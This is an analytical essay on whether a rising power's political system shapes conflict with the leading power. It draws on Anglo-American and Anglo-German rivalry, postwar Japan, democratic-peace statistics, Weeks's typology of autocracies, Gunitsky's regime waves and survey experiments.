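German manufacturers had copied Britain as freely as the Americans had. Alfred Krupp toured English steelworks under a false name in the late 1830s, and cutlers in Solingen stamped "Sheffield" on cheap knives. In 1887 Parliament responded with the Merchandise Marks Act, which required foreign goods that might pass for British to show where they came from. By then German products were improving, and buyers began to take the label as a recommendation. Ernest Williams's *Made in Germany*, published in 1896, alarmed readers by listing the many German goods in their homes.

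This alarm did not even lead to a trade war. Germany was one of Britain's best customers, and in 1906 British voters rejected the party that was campaigning for tariffs. British strategy changed because of the German fleet. The Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to building a battleship force that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy minister, meant to use as leverage against Britain. Germany had to catch up in steel and engineering before it could build this fleet, but catching up did not oblige it to do so. The United States was building a large navy in the same years, and Britain responded by bringing ships home from American waters.

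The rivalry with Germany helps explain which side Britain took in 1914. It explains less well why war broke out, since the crisis began in the Balkans and Britain was by then ahead in the naval race. Gill-Tiney (2023) points out in *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War* that historians still disagree over how much responsibility Germany bears. The case is therefore better evidence about why Britain distrusted Germany than about whether a rising autocracy causes a world war.

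### Why Britain trusted one and not the other

The political scientist Daniel Kliman explains the difference by how much outsiders could see and whom they could influence. He and Michael Green made the argument in *China's Risky Bet Against History* (The Diplomat, 2010), and Kliman developed it in his book *Fateful Transitions* (2014). In the United States, Congress debated foreign policy in public and newspapers reported the debates, so British officials could follow a change in policy before it took effect. They could also lobby senators, officials, businessmen and editors. According to Green and Kliman, British friends practically dictated the Open Door notes, in which Secretary of State John Hay asked the other powers to keep China open to trade with all countries.

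The Kaiser made German foreign policy in secret with a few advisers, and censors restricted the press. One British diplomat complained that "Germany is a mystery" and wondered whether it wanted to destroy England or to get something definite that England could help with. Without an answer, British officials judged Germany by its ships and its colonial quarrels. They had nobody to lobby except the Kaiser, whom they thought hostile and not quite sane. According to the Clements Center (2015), the book gives American mistrust of the Soviet Union as a later example of the same pattern.

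German politics was less opaque than this suggests. The Reichstag, elected by all men over 25, had to pass the Navy Laws, which publicly stated how many battleships Germany would have. Secrecy still made matters worse. In 1909 the Admiralty suspected that Germany was building faster than its published timetable, and Britain ordered eight battleships in a single year, though the German fleet turned out smaller than the Admiralty had predicted. The National Interest's *China and America* argues that such a spiral of perceptions magnified the German threat in British eyes. But a freer German press would have reassured Britain only if Germany's aims were harmless, and Tirpitz had designed his fleet with Britain in mind.

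Green and Kliman's best American example is also a problem for their argument. Salisbury could see that Cleveland's party faced a difficult election, so he dismissed the Venezuelan ultimatum as an "electioneering dodge". Yet according to Owen, he was the minister most willing to risk war over it. Someone who thinks a threat is a bluff has less reason to give way. American openness may well have made Britain less afraid of the United States, but it doesn't explain the British concession of 1896.

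Owen attributes the peace between Britain and the United States to shared liberal beliefs. After the Third Reform Act of 1884 gave many more British men the vote, some influential Americans began to regard Britain as a fellow democracy, and most Britons now trusted the United States. During the Venezuelan crisis, the German Kaiser sent a telegram congratulating the Boers of southern Africa on repelling a British raid. The telegram outraged the British public, which had stayed calm about an American ultimatum that could have led to war.

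Owen, Green and Kliman accept that shared language and ancestry probably contributed to this. But Britain and the United States already shared a language when they went to war in 1812, so language cannot explain why relations later improved. Many people in Britain also thought of Germans as relatives. The Kaiser was Queen Victoria's grandson, and in 1899 Chamberlain publicly proposed an understanding between Britain, Germany and the United States on the grounds of common race.

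Distance is a stronger rival explanation. The naval strategist Holmes (2014) stresses that Germany was close to Britain and had a powerful navy and an unpredictable ruler. Germany could threaten Britain itself, whereas the United States could threaten Canada and British trade. Realists add that Britain could no longer confront everyone at once and appeased the Americans to face Germany and Russia. Owen objects that this does not explain why Britain sided with the United States against Germany rather than with Germany against the United States, though distance at least partly answers that objection.

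Britain's other agreements also fit the realist account fairly well. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. France was a democracy, Japan was at best a partial one, and the tsar had fewer checks on his power than the Kaiser did. If closed government mattered most, Britain should have had worse relations with Russia than with Germany.

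Germany's defeat in 1918 removed Britain's nearest threat, so realists would expect Britain and the United States to become rivals. To some extent they did. According to War on the Rocks, at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 the Americans threatened Britain with an arms race that would bankrupt it, and made it give up its alliance with Japan. Britain gave way again and signed a treaty with the United States limiting both navies. Nearer threats therefore explain much of the timing of Britain's concessions, while the character of American politics made the concessions easier for British leaders and voters to accept. The sources do not show how Britain would have treated an equally distant and equally powerful autocracy.

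### Whether Germany's reputation followed the rivalry

Rivalry can also change how people classify a regime. *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace* (1995), by the political scientist Ido Oren, examines how two leading American scholars described imperial Germany. A Columbia University blog post, *Shifting perceptions of democracy*, summarises his findings. John Burgess, who founded the first American graduate school in political science, and Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist before he became president, both admired much about how Germany governed itself. Burgess kept his favourable opinion through the First World War, but Wilson changed his as the United States and Germany became rivals.

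Oren concludes that Americans define democracy in ways that make friends look like the United States and enemies look different. He points out that datasets give the United States nearly perfect scores for years in which it had slavery and women could not vote. An index by a Finnish researcher, by contrast, ranks Finland well above the United States. According to a description at Orell Füssli, Oren's later book extends the pattern to Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy. If he is right, some of the apparent link between autocracy and conflict exists because conflict makes a country look more autocratic.

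The political scientist R. J. Rummel, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Democratic Peace*, argues that Germany was plainly not a democracy in 1914. An unelected emperor decided to go to war, had direct authority over the army and could dismiss the chancellor. Rummel is right about those powers, and they did not change when Wilson changed his mind. People can also admire an efficient bureaucracy without believing that voters control it. Oren's finding therefore weakens explanations based on perception, such as Owen's, more than explanations based on who could take the country to war. It also concerns American professors, whereas the people who had to decide how to deal with Germany's rise were mostly British.

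### Japan before and after 1945

Imperial Japan was partly autocratic and rising fast, yet it was useful to Britain, the leading power, for two decades. In 1901 former prime minister Itō Hirobumi went to St Petersburg to offer Russia a free hand in Manchuria if Japan could have one in Korea. Russia refused. Japan signed its alliance with Britain in January 1902 and went to war with Russia two years later. Britain also wanted to contain Russia, so it had good reason to welcome a strong Japan.

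Japan became more dangerous to Britain and the United States in the 1930s, when its army gained control of the government. It invaded China and in 1941 attacked both Western powers. This supports the claim that political systems matter, though the Depression, trade barriers and an American oil embargo also pushed Japan towards war. The Polity scale, a common measure of regime type, runs from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. In Gill-Tiney's data, Japan scores 1 in every year from 1890 to 1937, so the scores do not reflect the loss of civilian control.

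After World War II, Japan caught up mainly by licensing foreign technology and improving it, with guidance from its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Some companies also stole technology. In 1982 an undercover FBI operation in Silicon Valley caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's secrets. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year and paid a fine of only $10,000, but its settlement with IBM cost far more.

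The Toshiba affair involved military security. A Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, in breach of Western export controls. When the sale became public in 1987, several members of Congress smashed Japanese electronics with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, had supplied the computer controls for the same machines. Norway was also a democratic ally, but Americans were far less angry at it, probably because they did not fear Norwegian industry.

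By then American companies had largely abandoned the memory chip market, and Silicon Valley looked spent, as Frey (2025) recalls in *How America outcompeted Japan*. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to give foreign producers better access to its market. The Reagan administration decided that Japan had broken the agreement and in April 1987 imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics.

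Public fear went further than trade policy. *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009) cites a poll taken shortly after Reagan left office in which Japan replaced the Soviet Union as the greatest perceived threat to the United States. Unpopular Front's *The Almost Rising Sun* describes a 1989 survey in which seven in ten Americans considered Japan's economy a greater threat than the Soviet Union. The Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* lists books such as *The Coming War with Japan*, which received serious attention in 1991.

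The polls partly reflect the end of the Cold War, which meant Japan could move to the top without becoming any more frightening. Prejudice also contributed. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece of the time, *Japan-Bashing, an Ugly American Tradition*, observed that the British and the Dutch were investing more in the United States than the Japanese were. Still, the episode shows that a country with free elections and a free press can frighten the leading power's public simply by catching up.

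Yet Japan and the United States did not become military rivals. Japan spent only about one percent of its national income on defence, American troops stayed on its territory, and its leaders mostly conceded or compromised in trade disputes. Democracy may explain this, but so may Japan's dependence on the United States for defence against the Soviet Union, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a quarrel. The American occupation after 1945 gave Japan both its democratic constitution and its military dependence, so the Japanese case alone cannot separate their effects.

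South Korea and Taiwan, also American allies, grew quickly and copied a great deal of foreign technology while they were still dictatorships. Both relied on American protection, and neither became a military rival of the United States. This suggests that protection can be enough to prevent rivalry, even without democracy, although both were too small to challenge the United States. France was a democracy, but it built its own nuclear weapons, left NATO's military command in 1966 and remained a difficult ally, although it was not overtaking a leading power.

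Japan never completed its rise either. Its stock market crashed in 1990 and its economy then stagnated for years. According to the Mercatus Center, MITI, Japan's trade and industry ministry, spent $400 million on a project to lead the world in advanced computing and artificial intelligence, then closed it after ten years and gave the software away. Nobody knows how the United States would have treated a Japan that had overtaken it and no longer needed American troops.

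### What the American rise meant for weaker countries

Unlike Britain, most of the countries the United States coerced as it rose were not strong enough to fight back. In 1846–48 the United States fought a war with Mexico, a fellow republic, and took about half of its territory. In April 1898, as the United States prepared to drive Spain out of Cuba, Congress promised to leave the island to its own people. Less than three years later, the Platt Amendment limited Cuba's freedom to make treaties, gave the United States a right to intervene there and required Cuba to provide land for naval stations. Cuba had no way to hold Congress to its earlier promise.

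The United States also took the Philippines from Spain, and Filipinos who had been fighting for independence now fought the Americans. Between 1899 and 1902 the war killed more than 4,000 American soldiers, about 20,000 Filipino fighters and perhaps 200,000 civilians, many of them through hunger and disease. American troops later occupied Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and Haiti, where they stayed for nineteen years. In 1917 the American-led police force dissolved Haiti's legislature after it refused to adopt a constitution that would let foreigners own land. In these cases a democracy both coerced weaker states and spread repression.

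None of this led to a war with another great power. Gill-Tiney's explanation is that rising powers are most likely to clash with established powers when they shut those powers out of weaker territories. Britain and its empire accounted for half of the Philippines' trade. Once the Americans had assured Britain that it could go on trading freely, it was content to let them have the islands. Germany had sent a fleet to Manila but would not act alone. On this account, open trade made the American rise safe for Britain but did nothing for the Filipinos. Part of the accommodation that Kliman admires was Britain letting the United States do as it liked with weaker countries.

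The access that reassured British diplomats was also unequal. In 1898 the Filipino revolutionary government sent a lawyer, Felipe Agoncillo, to plead its case. President McKinley received him only unofficially, and the negotiators deciding the islands' future in Paris refused to hear him. American elections gave Filipinos no protection either, because Filipinos could not vote in them. In 1900, with the war still going on, American voters re-elected McKinley.

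Other rising powers were often worse. German troops killed most of the Herero people and about half of the Nama in South West Africa between 1904 and 1908. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and gave it up only when it lost the Second World War. In the United States, opponents of empire could organise, and in 1902 a Senate committee held hearings on the army's use of torture in the Philippines. Congress promised the islands independence in 1916, and they became independent in 1946. Washington gave up its right to intervene in Cuba in 1934. These checks had some effect, but they took decades. Britain and France, which also had elected parliaments, kept much larger empires for longer.

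### How much a few cases can show

Green and Kliman's main comparison, between the United States and Germany, cannot support their claim that the importance of regime type is an "iron law of history". The two countries differed in political system, distance from Britain, language and approach to trade, and each of these differences would lead one to expect the outcome that occurred. A better test would be a democracy that overtook its near neighbour, or an autocracy that overtook a leading power across an ocean. Imperial Japan comes closest to the second case, and Britain made it an ally.

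Adding more rivalries to the comparison is of limited help. Lynch and Hoffman (2020) examine four, including those between Britain and France and between the United States and imperial Japan. They also survey recent studies and report that the vast majority of great-power transitions since 1500 involved a direct clash. But nearly all great powers were monarchies for most of that period, so one cannot tell from this figure whether democracies rise more peacefully.

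Comparisons of a few cases are better at refuting sweeping claims than at proving them. The American and postwar Japanese cases show that copying and catching up with the leading power do not inevitably lead to war with it. American conduct in Cuba, Haiti and the Philippines shows that a rising democracy can do serious harm. The cases are also compatible with the conditional version of the claim, in which catch-up gives a state power and its political system affects how it uses that power. But the American record suggests that the political system's effect depends heavily on whom the power is used against.

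Gill-Tiney's larger comparison covers thirteen rising powers between 1816 and 2010. The more autocratic ones tended to get into more disputes and to seek exclusive control of weaker countries more often, but the pattern is loose. He also counts how many of 368 disputes became violent clashes between major powers. The share was 19 percent for both democracies and mixed regimes and 15 percent for autocracies, and the margins of error overlap. The United States accounts for 17 of the democracies' 20 violent disputes, 16 of them between 1920 and 1960, so the democratic figure depends largely on one country in one period.

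## Statistical studies of regime type, war and the spread of regimes

Thirteen rising powers are too few to separate the effect of regime type from everything else that differed between them. Researchers who want more cases usually study all states, rising or not. They pair each state with every other state and record each pair, called a *dyad*, once a year, so France and Germany in 1913 are one observation and the same two states in 1914 are another. For each observation, they note how democratic the two states were and whether they had a dispute or a war that year. They can then test whether two democracies clash less often than other pairs that are about as far apart and have a similar balance of strength.

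Most of these studies take their conflict data from the Correlates of War project, whose dataset of militarised disputes goes back to 1816 and covers threats and displays of force as well as fighting. A dispute counts as a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) used data for 1976 to 2014 in which 1,178 of 267,344 observations, or 0.44 percent, involved a dispute, and only 90 involved a war. Because wars are so rare, many researchers study disputes instead, so a naval incident over fishing can count as much as an invasion.

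Many researchers measure democracy with the Polity scale and treat a score of 6 or higher as democratic. Others use V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines expert judgements on elections, voting rights, and freedom of association and expression.

These samples contain less information than their size suggests. Cuba and Nepal, for example, were at peace in 1980, but they had little to fight about. A single large war also produces many observations, because each country that joins it forms a new pair with every enemy. Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2018), in *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*, counted 583 cases of a pair at war between 1900 and 2000, out of about 606,000 observations. Those 583 cases come from far fewer separate wars.

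### Two democracies compared with one

In 1964 Dean Babst examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University, reports that most later studies confirm the pattern.

The few apparent exceptions are debatable. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. But Pakistan's generals planned the operation, and a few months later they overthrew the prime minister. Elections may protect a country's neighbours only if the elected government controls the army.

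The evidence that democracies are peaceful in general is much weaker. According to Democracy Action Lab, Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found in 1989 that democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, though they were less likely to let them grow into wars. Democracies also started conflicts with non-democracies.

The benefit of a democratic rising power therefore depends on its neighbours. If China became a settled democracy, it would form democratic pairs with the United States, Japan and South Korea, but mixed pairs with Russia, Vietnam and North Korea. Altman and colleagues cite estimates by Scott Bennett in which two autocracies were 35 percent less likely than a mixed pair to have a conflict, and two democracies 55 percent less likely. For wars alone, two democracies had an 82 percent lower risk than two autocracies. On these averages, a democratic China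 would be less likely to go to war with the United States but could have worse relations with Russia.

Researchers still disagree about why democracies rarely fight each other. Some think democratic leaders are used to compromising at home and do the same abroad. James Fearon argued in 1994 that voters punish leaders who back down from public threats, so democracies make fewer empty threats and their opponents take them more seriously. A fight with another democracy is also hard to justify, so opposition parties can attack a government that starts one, and voters may dislike it.

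Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell (2020), in *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace*, compared several ways of holding a government to account and found that elections mattered less for peace than an active civil society and the limits that courts and parliaments place on the executive. If so, other democracies have less reason to feel reassured by an elected leader who weakens those limits.

### The less democratic member of a pair

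Mixed pairs are the most dangerous, but similarity alone was not enough for peace in *An interactive model of democratic peace* (2021), the published version of Altman and colleagues' study. It describes each pair of countries by their average democracy score and the gap between their scores, so countries that score 1.0 and 0.8 have an average of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2. The higher the average, the lower the chance of a deadly dispute. Even quite different regimes could be peaceful if their average was high.

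In the 2018 draft, Altman and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb. A pair is at high risk if its average is no more than half its gap plus 0.25, and in a "zone of peace" if its average is at least half its gap plus 0.60. Allowing for distance, alliances and other factors, they found that the odds of war were about 40 times higher for high-risk pairs. The odds of a dispute were half as high for pairs in the zone of peace. No pair with an average above 0.61 fought a war in the twentieth century.

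The rule turns out to be simpler than it looks. If the two scores are *a* and *b*, with *b* the lower, then the average minus half the gap is

(*a* + *b*)/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2 = *b*.

So a pair is at high risk whenever its less democratic member scores 0.25 or less, and in the zone of peace whenever that member scores at least 0.60. China scores far below 0.25, so it and the United States are a high-risk pair whatever the American score. If China became fully democratic but the American score fell below 0.60, the pair would still be outside the zone of peace.

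Altman and colleagues drew these lines after seeing where the wars had occurred, so the figure of 40 describes the past century better than it predicts the next one. The vast majority of high-risk pairs also never fight.

### Whether something else explains the peace

Democracies tend to be rich, to trade with one another and to share allies, and any of these might keep them from fighting each other. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but not for any that nobody has thought of.

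Epidemiologists had the same problem with smoking. Some sceptics suggested that a hidden trait made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smoking was harmless and smokers got lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, the trait had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody could suggest a plausible trait that met this condition.

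Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, applied this reasoning to pairs of states. They calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among others to account for the whole pattern. A cause present in 2 percent of other pairs, for example, would have to be present in 94 percent of democratic ones. They conclude that none of the rival causes scholars have proposed is nearly strong enough.

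They add that the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. This comparison concerns only robustness to a hidden common cause. Scientists have much better reasons overall to believe that smoking causes cancer, including laboratory evidence of how it does so. The calculation also does not settle whether peace helps to produce democracy, as it might because governments under threat tend to centralise power.

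Gartzke (2007) gives the best-known rival explanation in *The Capitalist Peace*. He argues that rich countries gain less from conquest because much of their wealth is in skills and capital that an invader cannot easily seize. Open financial markets also give governments ways to settle disputes without fighting, and countries with similar interests have less to fight about. When Gartzke controlled for development, markets and shared interests, regime type no longer made a difference. If he is right, China's catch-up might make it less dangerous by making it richer and tying it into world markets, even if the Communist Party stayed in power.

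Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, replied that this result depends on leaving out certain communist countries and all data before 1966, and on adjusting for world regions. The omissions matter because they remove much of the early Cold War, when the great powers were sharply divided by politics and economics. An appendix to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests Gartzke's economic measures on parts of the data. Only financial openness in the 1980s, under one definition of democracy, was strong enough to account for the democratic peace.

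Part of this disagreement is about what to adjust for. Chiba and Gartzke (2021), in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, give the example of shared interests. If shared interests lead countries both to become democracies and to avoid fighting, a study that ignores them will overestimate democracy's effect on peace. But if democracy creates the shared interests that keep the peace, a study that adjusts for them will miss part of that effect. The same figures therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether democracy or shared interests came first.

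Chiba and Gartzke try to get around this by using fertility, which they take to affect democracy but not otherwise affect war. When women have fewer children, they have more time for education, paid work and politics, and families can spend more on each child's schooling, all of which helps democracy. In an ordinary analysis of neighbouring states from 1960 to 2010, they find the usual democratic peace. When they use fertility to isolate the effect of democracy, the democratic peace disappears, and democracies become more likely to start disputes, even with other democracies.

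This approach works only if fertility affects conflict through democracy alone, which nobody can test directly. Smaller families also change the number of young men, the workforce and perhaps parents' willingness to risk a son. Chiba and Gartzke adjust for income, infant mortality and urbanisation, but that may not be enough. Their study also counts minor disputes, whereas the evidence for the democratic peace is strongest for wars. The study is a good reason to doubt that anyone has measured exactly how much peace democracy causes, but a weaker reason to expect wars between democracies, which remain almost unknown.

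### Whether democracies need a common enemy

Democracies might get along partly because powerful autocracies threaten them all. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Permanent Friends?*, argue that democracies overlook their quarrels when they are few, but that democracy no longer identifies a state as a friend once it becomes common. Using data from 1816 to 2000, they estimate that the yearly chance of a dispute between two democracies almost tripled, though only to about 0.06 percent, as the democratic share of the world's states rose from 3 to 46 percent. Over the same range, the chance of a dispute between a full democracy and a full autocracy fell to about 0.07 percent, nearly the same as for two democracies.

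In their reply, *The Democratic Peace* (2013), Dafoe, Oneal and Russett corrected the data and the tests and found the opposite trend, with pairs of democracies becoming more peaceful as democracy spread. Because careful researchers can reverse the trend by recoding the same history, it would be unwise to rely on either version.

If a common enemy does hold democracies together, China's becoming a democracy would remove their strongest one. Relations between Washington and Beijing would improve, but the United States might quarrel more with Europe and Japan, and with China itself once neither country had a powerful autocracy to fear.

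### Trade between different regimes

Ito's study bears most directly on whether a country's economic behaviour or its regime matters more. He asks whether two states had fewer disputes in years when they traded more than usual with each other, and whether this depended on how they were governed. A government that must win elections has more reason than a one-party government to listen to firms and consumers who would lose from a war with a major customer.

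Ito found that more trade was associated with fewer disputes between democracies. The association was only about a quarter as strong between a democracy and an autocracy, and there was none between two autocracies. The effect was small even between democracies, where doubling trade lowered the yearly chance of a dispute by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

Supply chains look somewhat more promising for relations with China. When Ito replaced total trade with a measure of how much two countries use each other's parts and materials in their exports, the association in mixed pairs was more than half as strong as between democracies. Factories' dependence on foreign components may restrain an autocrat in a way that ordinary sales do not, because losing those components would threaten jobs and growth, on which his position may depend.

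These results favour the conditional version of the claim. They do not show that regime type matters more than trade, because Ito's method removes the direct effect of regime type before it measures the effect of trade. Trade is also not the same as technological catch-up. It is also unclear whether trade prevents disputes or peaceful countries trade more. Ito tried a standard method for separating these explanations but abandoned it because it did not work. He then used trade from earlier years and still found fewer disputes after more trade, which supports the first explanation but is not conclusive.

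### Autocracies differ too

Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), classifies autocracies by whether other powerful insiders can remove the leader and whether those insiders are civilians or soldiers. She calls a civilian regime that can restrain its leader a machine and a military one a junta. If nobody can restrain the leader, she calls a civilian leader a boss and a military one a strongman.

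Weeks found that in the second half of the twentieth century, machines were about as unlikely to start disputes as democracies, while juntas, bosses and strongmen started more. She argues that civilian insiders want to avoid the consequences of a failed war and can remove a leader who starts one, while military officers are more likely to see force as a normal tool of policy. In her account, a leader who has filled his government with people who depend on him can survive a defeat, and he hears little criticism before he attacks. Saddam Hussein, who invaded both Iran and Kuwait, fits her description of a boss because he rose through the Ba'ath Party rather than the army.

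Weeks's account counts against the view that states need free elections to be safe, since a party committee may restrain a leader too. It also means that China can become more dangerous without becoming less democratic. After Mao's death, its leaders shared power and retired fairly regularly. Xi Jinping abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. On this account, that change should worry other countries more than the continued absence of free elections.

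Expert ratings of how personal a regime is may be biased, because starting reckless wars can make a leader look more like a personal ruler. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union had collective leadership but still invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The regimes Weeks calls machines may be less likely to start disputes in general but still use force to control what they regard as theirs, which in China's case includes Taiwan.

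### The danger of a half-finished transition

Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder have long argued that countries moving toward democracy can be more prone to war than either stable autocracies or stable democracies. In 1995 they reported that states which moved from full autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the following decade as states that remained autocracies. Their book *Electing to Fight* (2005) limits this claim to transitions that stall in countries with weak institutions. Politicians there suddenly need mass support, but parties, courts and the press are too weak to hold them accountable. Nationalism is an easy way to win votes, and old elites such as generals can use it to protect their position.

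Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson re-examined the data in 2009. They found very few wars involving a country that fitted the description, and the statistical result depended entirely on the wars that broke up the Ottoman Empire before 1914. The mechanism is still plausible, as Serbia in the 1990s suggests, but it has little statistical support.

China is hard to classify because it has a capable civil service and tax system but lacks the independent courts, opposition parties and free press that Mansfield and Snyder think keep nationalist politicians in check. A transition there would also be the first in a nuclear power with an economy close in size to the leader's. The nearest precedent, the Soviet Union's collapse, did not lead to a war between great powers, but Russia was then shrinking rather than rising.

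### How often democracies intervene

Counts of disputes and wars leave out some of what strong states do to weak ones. In a dataset compiled in 2022, Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted nearly 400 American military interventions since 1776, about half of them since 1950. Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counted 64 secret and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. Dov Levin found that between 1946 and 2000 the United States interfered in 81 foreign elections, and the Soviet Union and Russia in 36.

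Democracies also seem less likely to intervene in one another. Tures (2001), in *Democracies as Intervening States*, excluded interventions that the local government had invited and found that free countries intervened in other free countries less often than expected from their numbers. But there are serious exceptions. The United States helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala in 1954 and worked to undermine Chile's before the coup of 1973. Nexon, in *Debating the Democratic Peace*, points out that such operations are hard to reconcile with the usual explanations of why democracies leave each other alone. They probably happened partly because they were secret, since voters and legislators cannot object to operations they don't know about.

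Sebastian Rosato used cases like these in 2003 to argue that the theory's logic fails. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, answered that a theory about probabilities can hold despite individual exceptions, and that Rosato's way of choosing cases was biased. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but it gives a small democracy little assurance that it will not be the next exception.

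Raw counts also mix small operations with large wars, and they cannot separate the effect of regime type from the effect of power. For most of this period, the United States was one of the few states whose military could reach almost any country in the world. The counts do show that free elections at home did not keep the strongest democracy from using force abroad often, and mostly against countries that could not retaliate.

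### How shifts in power spread regimes

A rising power can also change how other countries govern themselves. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) and his book *Aftershocks* (2017) that regimes spread in waves after a *hegemonic shock*. Such a shock is a sudden rise or fall of a leading state that changes the ranking of the great powers, and he identifies four in the twentieth century.

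| Shock | Main winners | Regimes that spread |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | The United States and its democratic allies | Democracy, especially in central and eastern Europe |
| Great Depression | Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union | Fascism and its imitators |
| Second World War | The United States and the Soviet Union | Democracy and communism |
| Soviet collapse | The United States | Democracy, in eastern Europe and much of Africa |

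Gunitsky describes three ways a shock can lead to a wave of regime change. The most direct is coercion. A victorious army can install a government when nobody is strong enough to stop it, as the Soviet Union did in Poland and the United States did in Japan. Another is influence, through trade, loans, aid and protection. A state that has suddenly become richer than its rivals can reward governments like its own and strengthen groups abroad that favour its system. The sale of surveillance technology would be a modern example.

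Emulation requires no effort by the rising state, because a shock lets people everywhere see which systems cope. In the 1930s, German unemployment fell rapidly while democracies struggled, and politicians from Romania to Brazil borrowed fascist methods and symbols. Most of them were copying what appeared to work rather than following German orders.

To test the argument, Gunitsky compared changes in the leading states' shares of power over the century with changes in regimes around the world. Shifts in power helped to predict the waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after he allowed for conditions inside each country and for the tendency of neighbours to imitate each other. In his account, waves recede because a shock brings together coalitions that would not normally cooperate and pushes countries into reforms they cannot sustain. By 1939 most of the new European democracies of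 1918 had become dictatorships.

In this account, a leading state's political system determines which kind of regime spreads, and its sudden gain in power determines how far that regime spreads. This is close to the conditional version of the claim. The account also implies that technological success has a political effect of its own, because an autocracy that visibly outperforms democracies makes autocracy more attractive to others, whether or not its leaders want to export it.

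One reason for doubt is that four shocks are very few, however many countries each one affected, and three of them ended with a victory for democracies. The shocks also did direct damage, which is hard to separate from the effects of the change in ranking. The Depression would have discredited elected governments even if Germany had not recovered, and the First World War destroyed the Russian, German, Austrian and Ottoman monarchies before admiration for Woodrow Wilson could play a part. Other regime changes happened without a shock of this kind, including Cuba's turn to communism and the long run of transitions to democracy that began in Portugal in 1974 and continued through Spain and much of Latin America.

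A leading state does not always promote its own system, as American support for friendly dictators during the Cold War showed. Gunitsky's theory also concerns sudden changes, whereas China has risen steadily over four decades. The 2008 financial crisis damaged the reputation of Western economies and improved China's, but no wave of one-party states followed. A breakthrough that quickly put one country far ahead would be closer to the cases Gunitsky studied.

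### What the data cannot show about one rising power

These studies estimate averages across many pairs of states, and in most pairs the states were weak, far apart or both. The question about China concerns one pair, in which both states have nuclear weapons and one is catching up with the other. Researchers usually adjust for relative strength, but that doesn't test whether regime type matters more as a state grows stronger, as the conditional version predicts. There are too few great powers to test that prediction well.

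The most relevant cases are those in which a rising democracy gained on a democratic leader. Britain and the United States from the 1890s to the 1920s, and the United States and Japan from the 1950s to the 1980s, provide about seventy years of such cases without a war. If the true risk of war had been 4 percent a year, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance of seventy peaceful years in a row, so the record cannot quite exclude a risk that high. Over a thirty-year rise, that risk would add up to a 70 percent chance of war.

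A risk close to zero fits the same seventy years much better. But Japan depended on American troops throughout, and an ocean separated both pairs, so those years may be a poor guide to a democratic China with its own nuclear weapons and a claim to Taiwan. A more precise estimate would have to use data from the thousands of other democratic pairs, such as Denmark and Portugal, and assume that two superpowers close to parity will behave in much the same way.

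## Survey experiments on how people judge a rising power

No two countries in the historical record differ only in their political system, so some researchers use hypothetical ones. In a survey experiment, people read a short description of a country and then say how threatening it seems, or whether their own country should attack it. A computer randomly assigns each person one version of the description. The country might be a democracy in one version and not in another, with every other detail the same. Random assignment spreads hawks, pacifists and inattentive readers about evenly across the groups, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the detail that changed.

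Survey respondents who are told that a country is a democracy may also assume that it is rich, Western or friendly, and react to that instead. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey have shown that people do make such assumptions. Researchers can limit the problem by specifying, for example, whether the country is an ally, but they can't anticipate every assumption.

### Attacking a democracy or an autocracy

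Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published the best-known of these experiments in 2013. They told 762 British and 1,273 American adults about a country that would soon have its first nuclear bomb, and asked whether their own armed forces should attack its nuclear sites. About 34 percent of the British and 53 percent of the Americans favoured an attack when the country was not a democracy. Support fell to about 21 and 42 percent when it was one, a net drop of roughly one respondent in eight.

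Tomz and Weeks also asked how likely the country was to threaten others, what losses a strike would bring, whether it would succeed and whether it would be immoral. People saw the democracy as less threatening and had more moral objections to attacking it, while their expectations about losses and success explained little of the gap in support for a strike. Only part of that gap reflects a prediction that a democracy will be less dangerous, because people who think an attack would be wrong might oppose it even if the country were dangerous.

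Tomz and Weeks assigned the regime at random but could not assign beliefs, so they could measure the overall gap with more certainty than the contribution of each motive. A respondent who disliked the strike for some other reason might have called it immoral to justify opposing it.

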